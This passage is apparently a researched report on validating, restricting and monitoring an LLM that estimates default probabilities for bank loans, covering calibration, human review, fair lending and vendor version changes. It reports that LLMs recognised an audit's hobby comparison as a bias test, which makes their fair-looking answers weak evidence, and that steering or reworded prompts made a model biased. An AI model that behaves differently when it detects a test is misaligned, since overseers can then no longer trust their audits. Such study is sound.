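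This preference does not extend to accounting rules. IFRS 9, the international standard on financial instruments, requires expected credit losses to reflect "an unbiased and probability-weighted amount". The US standard requires an allowance that reduces loans to the net amount the bank expects to collect. Neither standard therefore allows an extra margin for safety. An allowance of $20 million would understate this year's profit and raise a later year's when the losses did not occur. SR 11-7 noted in a footnote that adjustments for model uncertainty in public financial statements must comply with accounting rules.

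A bank may therefore need two corrected PDs from one LLM. If the economy was in its usual state, the illustrative bank would use 4.6% for capital and 4.0% for its accounts. In a recession the two figures would move further apart, because the capital PD is a long-run average, while the accounting PD has to reflect current conditions and forecasts.

If the bank prices loans using the overstated PD of 5.0%, each borrower pays $2,000 a year too much, and those who can get a better offer elsewhere will leave. If the bank refuses anyone with a PD above 5%, a company with a true PD of 4.5% will lose its loan when the LLM estimates 5.5%. Outcome tests on approved loans don't detect these mistaken refusals. Adding a capital margin to prices would also raise what borrowers pay, but by less. A PD of 4.6% would add $1,200 a year to the cost of each loan.

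The average matters least when the bank uses the LLM only to rank applicants and approves a fixed share of them. The tabular study likewise describes understated default rates as less relevant for an approval scorecard but a serious concern for a rating model used in risk management.

### Approving or rejecting a corrected model

The best argument for approval is that, as the tabular study points out, banks already commonly rank borrowers with one method and set the level of the PDs in a separate calibration step. A validator who rejected an LLM only because its raw PDs averaged 3.0% instead of 4.0% would be holding it to a higher standard than a generic scorecard, which usually needs the same kind of correction. Recalibration also keeps the bank from relying on weaker remedies, such as telling the LLM to correct itself or putting the default rate in its prompt.

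This argument assumes that the bias is roughly the same for every important group of borrowers. In the earlier variant with manufacturers and restaurants, the overall bias was zero, so a single intercept shift would have done nothing, even though the manufacturers needed a shift of −0.71 and the restaurants +0.42. A bank can estimate a separate shift for each group. The structured-beliefs study did this for different sources of forecasting questions, using a penalty to keep the shifts small. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) also lets the correction for LLM judges vary with features of each case, such as its topic.

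Estimating separate shifts takes far more data, though. For a group of 1,000 borrowers with a 4% default rate, the standard error of the shift is about 0.16 even if defaults are independent. The 95% range is about ±0.32, wider than the +0.30 correction. After one year, the illustrative bank couldn't show that two halves of its portfolio needed the same correction.

The law also limits how finely a bank can correct its PDs. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025), an audit of a financial technology lender, reconstructed risk scores that ignored race and sex. The scores were accurate for men but slightly overstated women's risk of default and tended to understate the risk of Black borrowers. Shifting the scores separately for each group could remove these errors, but US lenders generally can't set a borrower's PD by race or sex. They would have to find lawful information that explains the differences,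 or accept some error.

A correction is less reliable for an LLM than for a scorecard because it depends on the prompt and the LLM's version. When Yang gave GPT-3.5 a different role, its predicted write-off rate moved by 34 percentage points, so a shift fitted under one prompt would have been wrong for the other. Validators should therefore approve a correction only for one version of the LLM and one prompt, and require a new one if either changes. The correction can also become inaccurate as borrowers change, even if the model stays the same.

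SR 11-7 called for rejecting a model if its deficiencies were too severe to address within its framework. A steady shortfall of one point isn't that severe. A bias that changes sign between industries, or moves by several points when someone rewords the prompt, is a good reason to reject the LLM's PDs, because the bank has no single error to correct. If the vendor replaces the model without notice, the bank has another reason to reject them, since the correction may be out of date when the next loan is priced.

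The illustrative bank's evidence falls between these cases. The bank has one year of results, 80 defaults and no proof that the error is the same across its borrowers. That could justify provisionally shifting the PDs towards the default rate in its longer records, if the corrected PDs then pass a test on the next year's loans. It would not justify treating +0.30 as a known property of the LLM.

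## What limits on use would follow?

A validator who finds that an LLM understates the probability of default can limit what the bank uses these probabilities for, how much it lends based on them and how long it uses them. The illustrative bias does no harm if the bank only sorts files by risk, but if the bank uses these probabilities to approve loans, it will accept borrowers above its risk limit. Banks often make human review a condition of approval, but a loan officer is unlikely to notice an error of one percentage point.

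### From a finding to a limit

The most basic limit is a statement of permitted use. Under the OCC's framework for examiners, which imposes no duties, a bank may document what an AI system is and isn't designed to do, who may run it, which data it may read and what actions it may take. According to Morrison Foerster's summary, the document may also cover when a person must review the output or suspend the system, and the bank may revisit it after any material change. "Estimating credit risk" would be too vague a purpose for the illustrative LLM, because it covers both sorting a queue of applications and pricing $1 billion of loans.

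The Federal Reserve's 2026 guidance excludes LLMs, but a bank can still use its method for deciding how strict to be. Since materiality depends on purpose and exposure, the bank should assign a tier to each use of the LLM separately. The guidance suggests monitoring even immaterial models for conditions that could make them material.

The same guidance says that a bank extending a model beyond its original application should consider further analysis and review its existing controls. Moving from sorting files to pricing loans is such an extension, even if nobody changes the LLM or the prompt. A bank can easily miss the change, because a loan officer who sees a PD next to each file can start setting interest rates by it. Showing officers each file's rank instead of its PD would make that harder.

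A bank may also have to use a model before validation is complete, for example to meet an urgent business need. In that case, the guidance recommends telling the people affected about the model's limitations and considering controls such as limits on use or closer monitoring. The illustrative bank is roughly in this position, since it has one year of results and an unproven correction. The guidance doesn't specify how large a limit should be.

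One way to set an exposure cap is to divide the loss the bank would tolerate by the extra loss per dollar lent if the PDs are wrong. Suppose the illustrative bank would tolerate $1 million a year and wants to allow for PDs that are two percentage points too low. With a loss given default of 40%,

$$\text{cap} = \frac{\$1\text{ million}}{2\% \times 40\%} = \$125\text{ million},$$

or 250 loans. Allowing for an error of only one point would double the cap.

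A cap this small makes the bias harder to measure, because 250 loans are too few to distinguish a PD of 3% from one of 4%. The bank can avoid this problem by having the LLM score every application, but using the LLM's PDs to set the terms of only 250 loans and its existing method for the rest.

A conditional approval ends on its expiry date unless it is renewed, so the date should leave enough time to collect evidence. If the bank makes loans over six months and tracks each one for 12 months to see whether it defaults, it will not have the first full set of results until 18 months after lending begins. A 12-month approval would come up for renewal with almost no new evidence. Expiry only stops new lending, so the bank still needs the cap to limit losses on fixed-rate loans it has already made.

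### Uses that need an order and uses that need a level

A uniform error in the log-odds leaves the ranking unchanged, so it doesn't affect uses that depend only on the order of the files. The table shows how the illustrative bias would affect six uses and whether the bank could reverse the result, which is a factor in the OCC's framework.

| Use | What it needs | Effect of the bias | Can the bank reverse it? |
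|---|---|---|---|
| Sort files for review | Order | None | Yes, at once |
| Refer the riskiest 10% of files to a senior officer | Order | None | Yes, until the loan is made |
| Refer every file with a PD above 5% | Level | Misses true PDs between 5.0% and 6.6% | Yes, until the loan is made |
| Approve PDs up to 5% | Level | Accepts true PDs up to 6.6% | No, once the loan is made |
| Set a fixed interest rate | Level | Charges $2,000 a year too little on a $500,000 loan with a true PD of 4% | No, until the loan ends |
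| Set aside provisions | Level | $4 million too low | Yes, at the next reporting date |

A rule that refers files with PDs above 5% misses some of the borrowers whose risk the LLM has understated, while a rule that refers the riskiest 10% of files always refers 10%, even if the LLM's PDs are too low.

Validators still have to test the order. If the LLM understates risk for restaurants and overstates it for manufacturers, some restaurants will be too low in the queue. How the bank asks for a ranking can also affect the order. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, asked LLMs to rank four candidates at a time, and the candidate listed first gained 0.11 positions on average. A bank can avoid this effect by having the LLM score each file separately.

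The approval limit shows how a bias in the average becomes a different error at the margin. A stated PD of 5% has odds of 0.05/0.95. If the LLM's log-odds are 0.30 too low, the true odds are $e^{0.30} \approx 1.35$ times as high, so the true PD is

$$\frac{1.35 \times 0.05}{0.95 + 1.35 \times 0.05} \approx 6.6\%.$$

The error at the limit is 1.6 percentage points, more than the 1.0-point average, because the same shift in log-odds moves a higher PD further. Suppose the illustrative bank set the limit at 5% because the interest it charges can cover a yearly loss of up to 2% of the balance. A borrower with a true PD of 6.6% would cost it about 2.65% of the balance a year. On a $500,000 loan, that is roughly $3,300 a year more than the interest can cover.

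The total cost depends on how many borrowers have true PDs between 5.0% and 6.6%, and the signed bias doesn't measure that number. There may be more of them than the bank expects, because borrowers whom other lenders refuse have good reason to apply. The bank could restore its intended limit by lowering the cut-off to 3.75%, but only if the error is the same for every borrower.

### Does human review remove the bias?

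The OCC's framework distinguishes two kinds of human control, according to Morrison Foerster. A human in the loop reviews and approves an output before the bank uses it, while a human on the loop actively monitors the system and has the authority and practical ability to intervene.

Suppose an officer reviews each file and sets a final PD that gives weight $w$ to the LLM's estimate and the remaining weight to the officer's own. The bias of the final PDs is

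$$w\,b_{\text{LLM}} + (1 - w)\,b_{\text{officer}}.$$

An unbiased officer who gave the illustrative LLM a weight of 80% would leave a bias of −0.8 points. Review removes the whole bias only if the officer ignores the LLM or errs in the opposite direction by the right amount.

The November 2026 experiment in *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026) shows that people's errors and an AI's errors can offset each other. In it, 300 novices judged the probability that white blood cells in images were cancerous. They saw the right answer after judging each of the first 100 cells, an AI's prediction after each of the next 100, and neither for the last 180. The AI was about 94% accurate, but its original probabilities were too close to 50% for that level of accuracy. One group saw these probabilities, another saw recalibrated ones, and a third saw only the AI's yes/no classifications.

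Only the group that saw the original, miscalibrated probabilities became better calibrated, with its calibration error falling from 0.063 to 0.041 (0 is perfect). Accuracy rose by about three or four percentage points in all three groups. The participants' judgments had been too extreme at first, and the cautious AI made them less so. Participants adopted its general level of certainty without learning which cells deserved more certainty.

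This result doesn't support relying on officers to correct an LLM that understates default. The AI's main fault was excessive caution. It had little signed bias, since it classified 53.7% of the cells as cancerous when half were. If officers also picked up the general level of an LLM's estimates, they would pick up its signed bias. The study tested novices on one task in one session and measured their judgement after the AI was gone, whereas loan officers would keep using the LLM. The paper also cites an earlier experiment in which people's confidence moved towards an AI's average confidence, which worsened calibration for the majority who were already overconfident.

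*A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) describes a randomized trial in *npj Digital Medicine* that found evidence of over-reliance on AI. The researchers gave 48 physicians an AI that helped classify heart sounds, then reduced its reliability in steps from 90% to zero. The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%. Only 12.5% volunteered that the AI had got worse, and only 37.5% said so when asked directly. The trial tested a single skill in a laboratory, and 38% of the participants were still in training.

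The physicians who had to form their own view before seeing the AI's answer did worse in the final stage than those who saw the AI's answer first (52% against 65%). Officers who record their own PDs first can still serve as a challenger, but the bank shouldn't assume this step will make their final PDs more accurate.

Neither experiment involved lending, and a loan officer would have less chance of noticing the error than the physicians had. The physicians' AI eventually failed completely, while the illustrative LLM's PDs are wrong by one percentage point. After a year, an officer who had approved 100 loans it assessed would see four defaults on average instead of three. Even if the PDs were right, four or more defaults would occur about a third of the time.

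Experience may not help either. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that having an overseer doesn't make oversight reliable, and that extended use of AI erodes the skills overseers need. Their position paper draws on existing research into automation and reports no new experiment.

File-by-file review can still catch misread accounts, but a human on the loop is more useful against a bias in one direction, because one person can track the averages and suspend the LLM. The bank should also record the direction of overrides. If officers often approve borrowers the LLM would refuse but rarely refuse those it would approve, their review will add more risk to what the LLM has already understated.

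### When the bias differs between groups

In a variant of the running example, suppose the LLM's log-odds are 0.30 too low for companies owned by men and 0.30 too high for companies owned by women. Under the same 5% limit, the bank would accept men's companies with true PDs up to 6.6% and refuse women's companies with true PDs above 3.75%.

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act applies to business loans as well as consumer credit, as the National Consumer Law Center notes in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections Regulation B*. Regulation B, which implements the Act, used to recognize disparate impact, under which a lender could be liable for a neutral practice that harmed a protected group, even if the lender did not intend the harm. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) removed this test effective 21 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant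 Changes to Regulation B*.

The CFPB argued that the Act's text doesn't provide for disparate-impact claims. Opponents who sued reply that the Act's wording, which bans discrimination "on the basis of" protected characteristics, covers effects as well as intent (Consumer Finance Monitor, *Advocacy Groups and Private Companies File Lawsuit Against Revised ECOA Rule*, 2026). The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed another lawsuit on 29 October (Rouzer, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, 2026).

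National Mortgage News' *CFPB sued over new rule that would weaken fair-lending laws* reports that banks will no longer have a legal duty to test their algorithms for accidental bias. That may be too broad for mortgages. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, written before the change, notes that courts have also found disparate-impact liability under the Fair Housing Act. The CFPB's rule doesn't amend that Act. Intentional discrimination remains unlawful under both the Fair Housing Act and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. A bank that knew its LLM overstated the risk of women's companies, and kept using it to refuse them, would find it harder to show that the harm was accidental.

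Cooley lists three changes in the new rule, and none affects the duty to give applicants reasons for a refusal. The regulation requires specific reasons, so the illustrative bank couldn't simply tell a company that its PD was above 5%. It would have to say what in the application led to the refusal, such as high debt or falling income. If the bank can't establish the real reasons without relying on the LLM's own explanation, it shouldn't use the LLM to refuse applicants.

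Audits of LLM lending decisions have mostly tested whether the model treats identical applicants differently. In *Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (2025), LLMs recommended interest rates based on prompts that stated each applicant's race. With a simple prompt, the rate differed between otherwise identical black and white applicants in 51% of cases. The differences were smaller and less frequent when the prompt included more financial information.

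Vohra and Ravikiran tested newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, with 40,726 requests about job applicants, borrowers and patients. The applications they compared were identical except for the name. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups showed a significant difference after correction for multiple tests. In lending, however, the ranking test was too imprecise to rule out a penalty as large as the biggest one found in an earlier study of charitable aid.

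The same study shows how a bank's own audit could mislead it. When the models ranked applications side by side that were identical or differed only in a hobby, they always gave them equal ranks. Asked afterwards what the hobby comparison was for, the models described it as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. Equal ranks in an obvious test are therefore weak evidence of how an LLM treats real applicants, whose files differ in many ways.

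Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, created 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in whether the applicant had a name associated with Black or white Americans. Gemma 3, a 12-billion-parameter open model, showed no difference in approvals, but its internal activity differed between the names. When the researchers amplified that difference in the model's middle layers, they could reverse nearly all of certain decisions. Another LLM also wrote prompts that made Gemma biased against applicants with Black-associated names without explicitly asking for bias. A bank would not normally alter a model's internal activity, but it might well change a prompt, so it should repeat its fairness tests after each prompt change.

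Tests that swap names can't measure whether signed bias differs between groups. An LLM could give identical files identical PDs and still understate risk for one group, because the files may omit something relevant that differs between groups. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* found such errors in a conventional model, along with differences in profit consistent with them. Across 79,251 loans, the lender earned 7.7% a year on loans to Black borrowers, compared with 8.3% to 8.8% on loans to white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. It earned 9.1% on loans to women and 8.3% on loans to men.

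Measuring these differences requires loan outcomes and some knowledge of who the borrowers are. The fintech platform couldn't legally collect its applicants' race or sex, so it estimated them from names and addresses. Until a bank has such evidence for its LLM, it has good reason to let only a small amount of lending depend on the LLM's cut-offs, even if the average PD is right.

### A sample restriction

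The table lists terms that validators could impose on the illustrative bank. These terms allow the LLM to score every application, so the bank can collect evidence about the LLM's PDs before raising the cap.

| Term | Illustrative restriction |
|---|---|
| Approved model | One fixed version of the LLM, with one prompt and one method of obtaining the PD |
| Use without a cap | Sorting company loan applications for review, with officers shown ranks instead of PDs |
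| Use up to the cap | Pricing company loans and applying the 5% approval limit, after shifting the PDs to match the default rate in the bank's longer records |
| Cap | $125 million of loans, or 250 loans; the existing method sets the terms of all others |
| Prohibited uses | Provisions, regulatory capital, personal loans and written recommendations to approve or refuse |
| Review of each file | An officer checks the facts the LLM relied on and records the reason for any override and its direction |
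| Power to suspend | A named manager outside the lending unit can return all lending to the existing method |
| Fair lending | The bank removes owners' names from files, repeats its fairness tests after any change of prompt, and refuses a loan only for specific reasons that an officer can confirm from the file |
| Expiry | After 18 months, or immediately if the LLM's version or the prompt changes |
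| New uses | Validators must approve each one first, even if the LLM and prompt stay the same |

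## Can monitoring catch a change in the bias?

If a new version of the LLM changes the bias, a bank can detect the change within days by running the old and new versions on the same loan files. The bank can't detect a change caused by the borrowers or the economy until it has waited 12 months to see which loans default. By then, the vendor may have retired the version that made the forecasts.

### Versions that retire before the results arrive

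Ongoing monitoring tests whether a model still performs as expected after approval. The Federal Reserve's 2026 guidance, which excludes LLMs, lists products, exposures, activities, clients, the relevance of the data and market conditions as things that might change, but not the model itself. A scorecard stays the same until the bank changes it, whereas the vendor decides how long a commercial LLM stays available.

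Anthropic's *Model deprecations* sets a minimum of 60 days' notice for retiring a public model. OpenAI promises six months' notice for its general models and three for specialized variants, but may give only two weeks for previews. However, it lists GPT-4.1 with three months between notice and shutdown. Microsoft, which hosts models from many developers, normally retires a model 18 months after its general release and grants no extensions.

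On 8 October 2026, Google began answering requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash, released eight weeks earlier, with Gemini 3.8 Flash. According to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which republishes Google's announcements, Google will also start answering requests for Gemini 4 Argon with another model on 15 December, nine weeks after Argon's release and two weeks after announcing the change.

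| Service | Example | Time from version date or release to retirement | What happens to later requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.1 | 12 months | They fail |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14 months | They fail |
| OpenAI | GPT-5 | 16 months | They fail |
| Microsoft | Standard schedule | 18 months | A newer model answers, unless the customer has opted out |
| Google's Gemini API | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 8 weeks | A newer model answers |

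If a bank had used Claude Sonnet 4.5 for all 14 months until the model retired, only loans from the first two months would have reached their 12-month mark by then. The illustrative bank's 18-month approval, which ends if the version changes, would rarely run its full term.

A failed request is safer for a bank than a redirected one, because lending stops and somebody investigates. If the vendor redirects the request, the bank still receives a PD, but from a model that nobody at the bank has tested. The same developer can do either, since Google stated in its Cloud documentation that requests to a retired model on that platform typically return an error.

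Direct evidence on how PDs change between versions is scarce, but two studies described earlier include successive models from the same developer. On the questions about scientific advances, GPT-4o answered "yes" 21 points too rarely and GPT-5.4 19 points too often. In the tests by Cho and Koshiyama, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B had a Skew of +9.0 and the similar-sized Qwen3-8B had one of +2.1, while Meta's Llama 3.1-70B and Llama 3.3-70B were almost the same (+12.2 and +13.1). Neither study set out to compare versions, but the results suggest that a bank can't assume either that a new version will behave like the last one or that it will behave differently.

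### Fixed versions and fixed loan files

A bank can monitor an LLM using version records, a fixed set of test files, drift measures, missed payments and defaults. These five layers give results at different speeds.

The bank should request a dated version instead of an alias such as "latest", which the vendor can point at a new model, and store the version's name with every PD. Its contract should require the vendor to give notice of any change. On Microsoft's service, the bank can also choose a setting that makes the LLM stop working when its version is retired instead of upgrading. The bank should keep prompts and test files on its own systems, because a vendor can withdraw the tools that store them. OpenAI set 30 November 2026 as the shutdown date for its prompt storage feature and its evaluation tool.

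As the Gemini case shows, even a fixed name doesn't guarantee a fixed model. The bank therefore needs a set of loan files that it runs through the LLM after every announced change, and regularly in between in case of an unannounced one. As with a challenger model, the true PDs cancel out of the comparison:

$$\bar{p}_{\text{new}} - \bar{p}_{\text{old}} = b_{\text{new}} - b_{\text{old}}.$$

The change in the average PD on those files equals the change in the signed bias. Suppose the illustrative bank runs 200 files through both versions, and the average PD falls from 3.0% to 2.5%. If the change varies between files with a standard deviation of two percentage points, its standard error is 0.14 points, so a fall of half a point is 3.5 standard errors. Detecting a half-point bias from defaults would take a year of outcomes for about 7,600 borrowers.

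The comparison also makes default results useful when they arrive after a version has been retired. If they show that the retired version had a bias of −1.0 point, its replacement has a bias of about −1.5 points, and the correction to the log-odds would have to rise from +0.30 to about +0.49. This works only if the bank ran both versions while both were available, because after retirement it has only the old version's stored answers. Microsoft usually offers the replacement for testing about 90 days before retirement, but only about 30 days before for customers with reserved capacity.

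The bank should store several answers per file, because the same LLM can give different answers to the same question. It may no longer be able to reduce this variation by lowering the temperature, because Anthropic removed the temperature setting in the October 2026 version of its interface and Google deprecated its own in July. Losing the setting could also change the PDs. In the earlier example of counting "yes" answers, a 4% chance of "yes" appeared as 0.2% at a temperature of 0.5. If the bank had to return to a temperature of 1, its measured PD would rise twentyfold even though the model had not changed.

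Files from old loans risk leakage, because a newer version of the model may have learned which borrowers defaulted. The bank should regularly add recent or invented files and run both the old and new versions on them whenever it switches.

Some files should form a series of increasing risk, such as four copies of one company's file with steadily rising debt. The PD should rise at each step, and the bank can check this without outcome data. Cho and Koshiyama ran a similar test with 96 items on five models and found that between 27% and 47% of the results moved the wrong way. If such reversals increase after an update, the model may be ordering PDs less reliably, which the average PD wouldn't show.

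### Inverted pairs as an early alarm

A bank can also rerun the 60 inverted pairs of OptimismBench on each new version. This needs no customer data and no outcomes. GPT-5.4's Skew had a standard deviation of 7.0 points across scenarios, so the standard error of its average is $7.0/\sqrt{60} \approx 0.9$ points. If the results for two versions are independent, the standard error of the difference between them is

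$$\sqrt{0.9^2 + 0.9^2} \approx 1.3 \text{ points},$$

and a change of 3 points is about 2.3 standard errors.

Comparing the versions scenario by scenario makes a change easier to detect, because some scenarios produce a high Skew in most models. In Cho and Koshiyama's analysis, scenarios and subject areas together account for about 43% of the variance left after removing differences between models. If two versions share that much of the variance, the standard error of the difference falls to about 1.0 point, and the same change is about 3.1 standard errors. Two versions of one model probably share more. For GLM-4.7-flash, whose spread was 11.9 points, a 3-point change would be only 1.4 standard errors if the runs were independent.

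An alarm of this kind shows that the model's probability judgements have changed, but not whether its PDs have become too high or too low, because Skew adds the errors in two answers. Skew can also miss important changes. If an update lowered the illustrative LLM's average PD from 3% to 2% and raised its probability of repayment from 97% to 98%, Skew would still be zero. A Skew alarm, which comes from scenarios unrelated to credit, is a good reason to run more loan files through the new version, but not to adjust any PDs.

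### Drift in the applications and the PDs

A bank's applicants can change even if its LLM doesn't. Uddin (2026), in *A Regulatory Governance Framework for AI-Driven Financial Fraud Detection in U.S. Banking*, tested fraud models on transactions from a later period. A neural network's AUC fell from 0.921 to 0.858, while the AUC of XGBoost, a standard machine-learning method, fell by only 0.002. A bank therefore can't use how well its scorecard has lasted to judge how fast its LLM will go out of date.

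Banks often measure drift with the population stability index (PSI). An analyst divides a variable into bands and compares the share of applicants in each band now, $a_k$, with the share in a reference period, $r_k$:

$$\text{PSI} = \sum_k (a_k - r_k)\ln\frac{a_k}{r_k}.$$

By a common rule of thumb, a PSI below 0.1 indicates stability and one above 0.25 indicates a major shift. A bank can apply the index to inputs, such as industry or file length, and to the PDs.

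The PSI doesn't show whether PDs have risen or fallen, and it can miss a costly change in their average. Suppose the illustrative LLM's PDs fall into three bands with averages of 1%, 3% and 5%.

| Band average | Share in reference period | Share now |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 25% | 38% |
| 3% | 50% | 46% |
| 5% | 25% | 16% |

The PSI is 0.098, which counts as stable, but the average PD has fallen from 3.0% to 2.56%. If the borrowers are as risky as before, the predicted loss on $1 billion of loans is now another $1.8 million too low.

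A better measure is the monthly gap between the LLM's average PD and the scorecard's on the same applications. The gap is signed, so it shows whether the LLM's PDs have risen or fallen relative to the scorecard's. Safer applicants should lower both averages, but a change in the LLM moves only its own. If the gap changes but the LLM still gives the fixed files the same PDs, the cause is probably a change in the applications.

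A change in the model's PDs may come from the paperwork rather than the borrowers. When Cho and Koshiyama added one favourable sentence to a scenario, for example about a founder's experience, the estimates from GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose by 13 to 15 points. An unfavourable sentence lowered them by 7 to 10 points. A new standard paragraph in the bank's loan files could therefore shift every borrower's PD at once.

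### Missed payments and defaults

Missed payments indicate the borrowers' real risk earlier than defaults do. Suppose the illustrative bank's records show that for every two borrowers who default within 12 months, three miss a payment within six. The LLM's 60 expected defaults then imply that 90 borrowers will miss a payment within six months, but 120 do. If borrowers were independent and the ratio held exactly, the gap would be about 3.2 standard errors, compared with 2.6 for the defaults six months later. The ratio may not hold in a recession, or if the bank lets struggling borrowers postpone payments.

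For defaults, a single test at the end of each year can dilute a recent change with months of good results. A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart avoids this. Let $e_t$ be the signed bias in group $t$ of loans, in percentage points. To detect PDs that are too low, the analyst starts at zero and calculates

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} - e_t - k).$$

The allowance $k$, here 0.5 points, is usually half the bias the bank wants to detect. Small errors leave $S_t$ at or near zero, while repeated shortfalls accumulate until it reaches an alarm threshold, here 2 points. A second chart with $+e_t$ detects PDs that are too high.

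In this illustrative example, the bank makes 500 loans a quarter and has corrected its PDs to 4.0%. An update then lowers them to 3.0% from the third group onwards.

| Group | Average PD | Defaults | Signed bias (points) | $S_t$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0% | 19 | +0.2 | 0 |
| 2 | 4.0% | 21 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 3 | 3.0% | 22 | −1.4 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 3.0% | 18 | −0.6 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 3.0% | 21 | −1.2 | 1.7 |
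| 6 | 3.0% | 21 | −1.2 | 2.4 |

The sixth group of loans triggers the alarm. The results for that group take another 12 months to come in, so the bank learns of the change two years after the update. With the fixed files, the bank would have detected it on the first day.

The chart also can't distinguish a biased LLM from a bad economy. With a true long-run PD of 4% and an asset correlation of 0.05, one year in twenty would have a default rate above about 7.8%. A single group at that rate would set off the alarm even if the PDs were right as long-run averages. The bank should keep the same chart for loans priced with its existing method. If both charts set off an alarm, the economy is the more likely cause, and the bank should review all its lending before it concludes that the LLM is at fault.

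### Alarm thresholds and the power to suspend

Many banks sort monitoring results into green, amber and red zones. The illustrative bank might use these:

| Zone | Change in average PD on the fixed files | CUSUM | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | Under 0.25 points | Under 1 | Continue |
| Amber | 0.25 to 0.5 points | 1 to 2 | Validators investigate, and the lending cap can't rise |
| Red | Over 0.5 points | 2 or more | All lending returns to the existing method |

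The zones for the fixed files apply to changes in either direction. If the LLM's PDs were half a point lower, the bank would underestimate losses on the $125 million it may lend using the LLM by an extra $250,000 a year, a quarter of what it will tolerate.

Repeated testing produces false alarms. A bank that runs one test a month at the 5% level has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, and with five independent tests a month the chance is 95%. If staff see that most alarms are false, they will start to ignore them. With the standard error of 0.14 points from earlier, a comparison of two versions with the same bias would land in the amber zone about 8% of the time and almost never in the red. That rate is acceptable if an amber result leads only to an investigation.

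The CUSUM threshold involves a similar choice between fewer false alarms and faster detection. If defaults were independent, a threshold of 2 points would give a false alarm roughly once in 15 years, and the chart would take four or five quarterly groups on average to detect a one-point bias. Raising the threshold to 3 points would reduce false alarms to about one in 50 years but delay detection by about two more quarters.

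According to Morrison Foerster, the OCC's framework for examiners suggests that a bank may base its thresholds and escalation on the consequences of an error, the tool's expected variability and how fast the tool changes. For more consequential uses, a bank may also document and test how it would suspend the tool and recover. The illustrative bank's existing method already sets the terms of all but 250 loans, so a suspension would cause little disruption.

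A red result should therefore suspend the LLM automatically, because if suspension required a decision, the lending unit, which benefits from low PDs, could argue for delay. The named manager outside the lending unit should also be able to suspend the LLM earlier and should decide when to resume using it.

### Changes that require full revalidation

The Federal Reserve's guidance ties the timing of validation partly to how often and how much a model changes. For an LLM, the bank should decide in advance which changes require a full review and which require only a rerun of the fixed files.

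| Change | Response |
|---|---|
| New LLM version, including one the vendor substitutes | Full revalidation before any lending |
| New prompt or method of obtaining the PD | Full revalidation before any lending |
| New use or new type of borrower | Full revalidation for that use |
| Red result on the fixed files | Suspension, then full revalidation |
| Same version on another company's servers | Rerun the fixed files |
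| New interface settings or loan-file template | Rerun the fixed files, and revalidate if the result is amber or red |
| Security patch | Rerun the fixed files |

Microsoft says that its security patches don't affect a model's outputs, and the bank can easily check this with a rerun. For a new template, the bank has to run the same borrowers in both the old and new formats.

Full revalidation repeats the tests of ranking, fairness and important groups of borrowers, and fits a new correction. It can't include defaults on loans priced by the new version, because there aren't any yet. The validators have to rely on the old version's results and the measured change between versions, so they should approve the new version provisionally and keep the cap low.

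If a vendor replaced its models every two months, the bank would have to revalidate almost continuously. It would do better to choose a service that keeps each version available for longer, or an open-weight LLM that it can run unchanged until it has observed the defaults.

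## Where do the frameworks fall short for general-purpose models?

Model risk management assumes that a bank can examine a model's design, that the model has a defined purpose, and that the same input gives the same output. A commercial LLM usually meets none of these assumptions. A bank can control random variation between answers fairly easily, and it can decide by policy what counts as one model. The more serious gaps are that the bank has no good substitute for reviewing the LLM's design, and that no single bank can see an error it shares with its competitors.

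### A design the bank can't inspect

A review of conceptual soundness normally gives a bank a reason to trust next year's PDs before the defaults occur. For a logistic scorecard, the bank can rely on the fitting method, which matches the average PD to past defaults. Nothing in the known design of a commercial LLM ties its average PD to any default rate, and the bank can't see the training data.

Bhattacharyya and colleagues at Wells Fargo call it "virtually impossible" to test the integrity of such data. They propose instead that validators review published research on the LLM and examine why the bank chose its prompt and settings. This helps little when the LLM estimates a probability of default, because hardly any published research reports whether a current LLM's estimates are too high or too low.

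In their 2026 guidance, the US agencies, including the Federal Reserve, accept that interpretability measures or benchmarking may be more practical when a model's theory is hard to evaluate. They also keep vendor models within the scope of validation when the vendor withholds code, data or methods. For an LLM, benchmarking would show only the difference between two models' biases, as explained earlier, and interpretability measures have a different limitation.

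SHAP, a widely used interpretability method, splits each prediction into a starting value and a contribution from each input:

$$p_i = \phi_0 + \sum_j \phi_{ij},$$

where $\phi_0$ is the model's average PD over a reference group and $\phi_{ij}$ is the contribution of fact $j$ about borrower $i$. Suppose the illustrative LLM gives a company a PD of 5%. SHAP might start from the 3.0% average, add 1.5 points for high debt and add 0.5 points for falling sales. If the LLM had no bias and every PD were one point higher, SHAP would start from 4.0% and add the same 1.5 and 0.5 points. The validator would see equally sensible reasons in both cases, because a uniform error sits entirely in the starting value. (Bhattacharyya and colleagues also warn that SHAP is costly to compute for an LLM and may only assign contributions to single words.)

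Banks already use scores they can't inspect. A credit bureau doesn't disclose its full formula, yet lenders rely on its scores after matching them to default rates on their own loans. A bank could recalibrate the LLM's default probabilities in the same way, and validators can inspect the recalibration even though they can't inspect the LLM.

This answers much of the objection, but it doesn't show that the relationship will hold next year. A bureau builds its score from payment records to predict missed payments, so a validator has some reason to expect the relationship to last. An LLM's developer didn't build the model for that purpose, and may retire the version before the first defaults occur. The bank can learn whether the correction lasts only by waiting for results.

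### One model or many?

*The do-it-all machine* (Xiao, 2026) describes banks as racing to understand the risks of "multi-purpose bots". One practical difficulty is how to list such a bot in a bank's model inventory, because the 2026 guidance defines a model as a "method, system, or approach", which could mean the LLM itself or each combination of LLM, prompt and use.

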